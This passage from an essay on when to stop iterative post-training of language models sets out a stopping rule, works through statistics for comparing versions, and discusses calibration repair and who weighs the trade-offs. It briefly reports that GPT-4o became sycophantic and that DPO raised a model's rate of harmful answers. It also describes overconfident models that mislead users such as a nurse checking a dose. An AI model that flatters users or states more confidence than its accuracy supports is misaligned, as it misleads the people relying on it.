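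Filtering can remove knowledge very effectively. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing medical text from pre-training made a 1.8-billion-parameter model learn medicine as slowly as if it had 7,000 times less computing power, and that the effect grew with model size. A model can't easily work out medical facts it has never read, but it may infer a habit from thousands of answers that each show a trace of it.

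### A stopping rule

No remedy is reliable enough to replace a decision about when a version is good enough. A team could make that decision as follows:

1. Name the properties that must not fall, such as calibration, arithmetic and willingness to answer harmless requests, and choose a test for each.
2. Before the round begins, decide how far each one may fall.
3. Test the chosen candidate on fresh prompts that played no part in training or selection.
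4. Compare each gain and loss with its measurement error.
5. Keep an earlier checkpoint that passed the same tests, and go back to it if the candidate fails.

A team has to set the limits before it sees any results, because it will find it easy to excuse a loss once it has seen an attractive gain. The limits should also apply to the total change since a fixed earlier version. Otherwise, a model that is allowed to lose 2 points of calibration per round could lose 10 over five rounds without failing. The fifth step would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when it rolled GPT-4o back to a version that was also sycophantic.

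Suppose a new version wins 52% of comparisons with the current one, 2 points more than an even split, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 6 points to 10. The team had set a limit of 2 points on that increase. With 2,000 fresh prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so the gain is about 1.8 standard errors. A version that was no better would do at least this well about 4% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. If the standard error of the calibration change is 1 point, the increase is four standard errors above zero and two above the limit, so the version fails. With the same 2-point gain on 10,000 prompts, the team could be confident that the gain was real, but the version would still fail because of its calibration error.

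Closer cases depend on whether the team requires evidence that the loss exceeds the limit or evidence that it doesn't. If ECE had risen by only 1 point, the measured increase would be within the limit, but the true increase could plausibly be as high as 2.6 points. That may be acceptable for a minor property. Where a loss would be dangerous, the team should require evidence that it is below the limit, which here would take about 2.7 times as many questions.

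If a round fails the test, the team may still be able to salvage it with an earlier checkpoint from the same run, a blend with the starting model or a repair aimed at calibration. Zhang and colleagues' calibration repair takes little extra computation, because some training methods already generate the attempts needed to measure a model's success rate. But it can overcorrect. On science questions, it took Qwen3-8B from severe overconfidence to underconfidence, with an average confidence of 38% and an accuracy of 50%. Any repaired version is a new candidate, so it needs another fresh test.

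A team should consider ending the series when repaired candidates keep failing, or when the gains become too small to be worth confirming. The team would need about 20,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point in win rate. Human comparisons would cost about $350,000 at the earlier estimate of $18 each.

### Who decides what a point is worth?

Fixed limits rule out some trades that users might want. Developers can instead decide how many points of one property a point of another is worth. In the invented example, releasing the new version makes sense if a point of calibration is worth less than half a point of win rate.

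In every 1,000 comparisons, the new version wins 40 more than it loses. If its accuracy hasn't changed and all the added calibration error is overconfidence, its stated confidence also implies 40 more correct answers per 1,000 than before, even though it gets no more right. Someone looking for gift ideas might accept that, but a nurse checking a dose should not.

The win rate can't settle the matter, because raters judge one answer at a time and calibration can only be measured over many. In practice the developer decides how much of one quality to give up for another, often without writing it down. Setting the weights on different rewards involves such a decision, and so does trusting an A/B test over the testers' doubts. Publishing the limits would at least let users see which losses a developer was prepared to accept. There is also a good case for leaving the final decision on serious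 harms to people who aren't responsible for the product's growth.

### The case for continuing

A model that is no longer tuned keeps all its known faults and stays vulnerable to jailbreaks discovered after its release. A limit on losses should therefore not automatically block an urgent repair, though someone should have to justify the exception.

The Olmo results show how a team can miss a better model by stopping too early. A team that saw ordinary DPO raise the larger model's rate of harmful answers from 9.0% to 14.3% might have decided to keep the SFT version. Bhalla and colleagues instead repaired the data and ran DPO again. The resulting model gave fewer harmful answers than the SFT version, answered more harmless requests and was 10 points more accurate.
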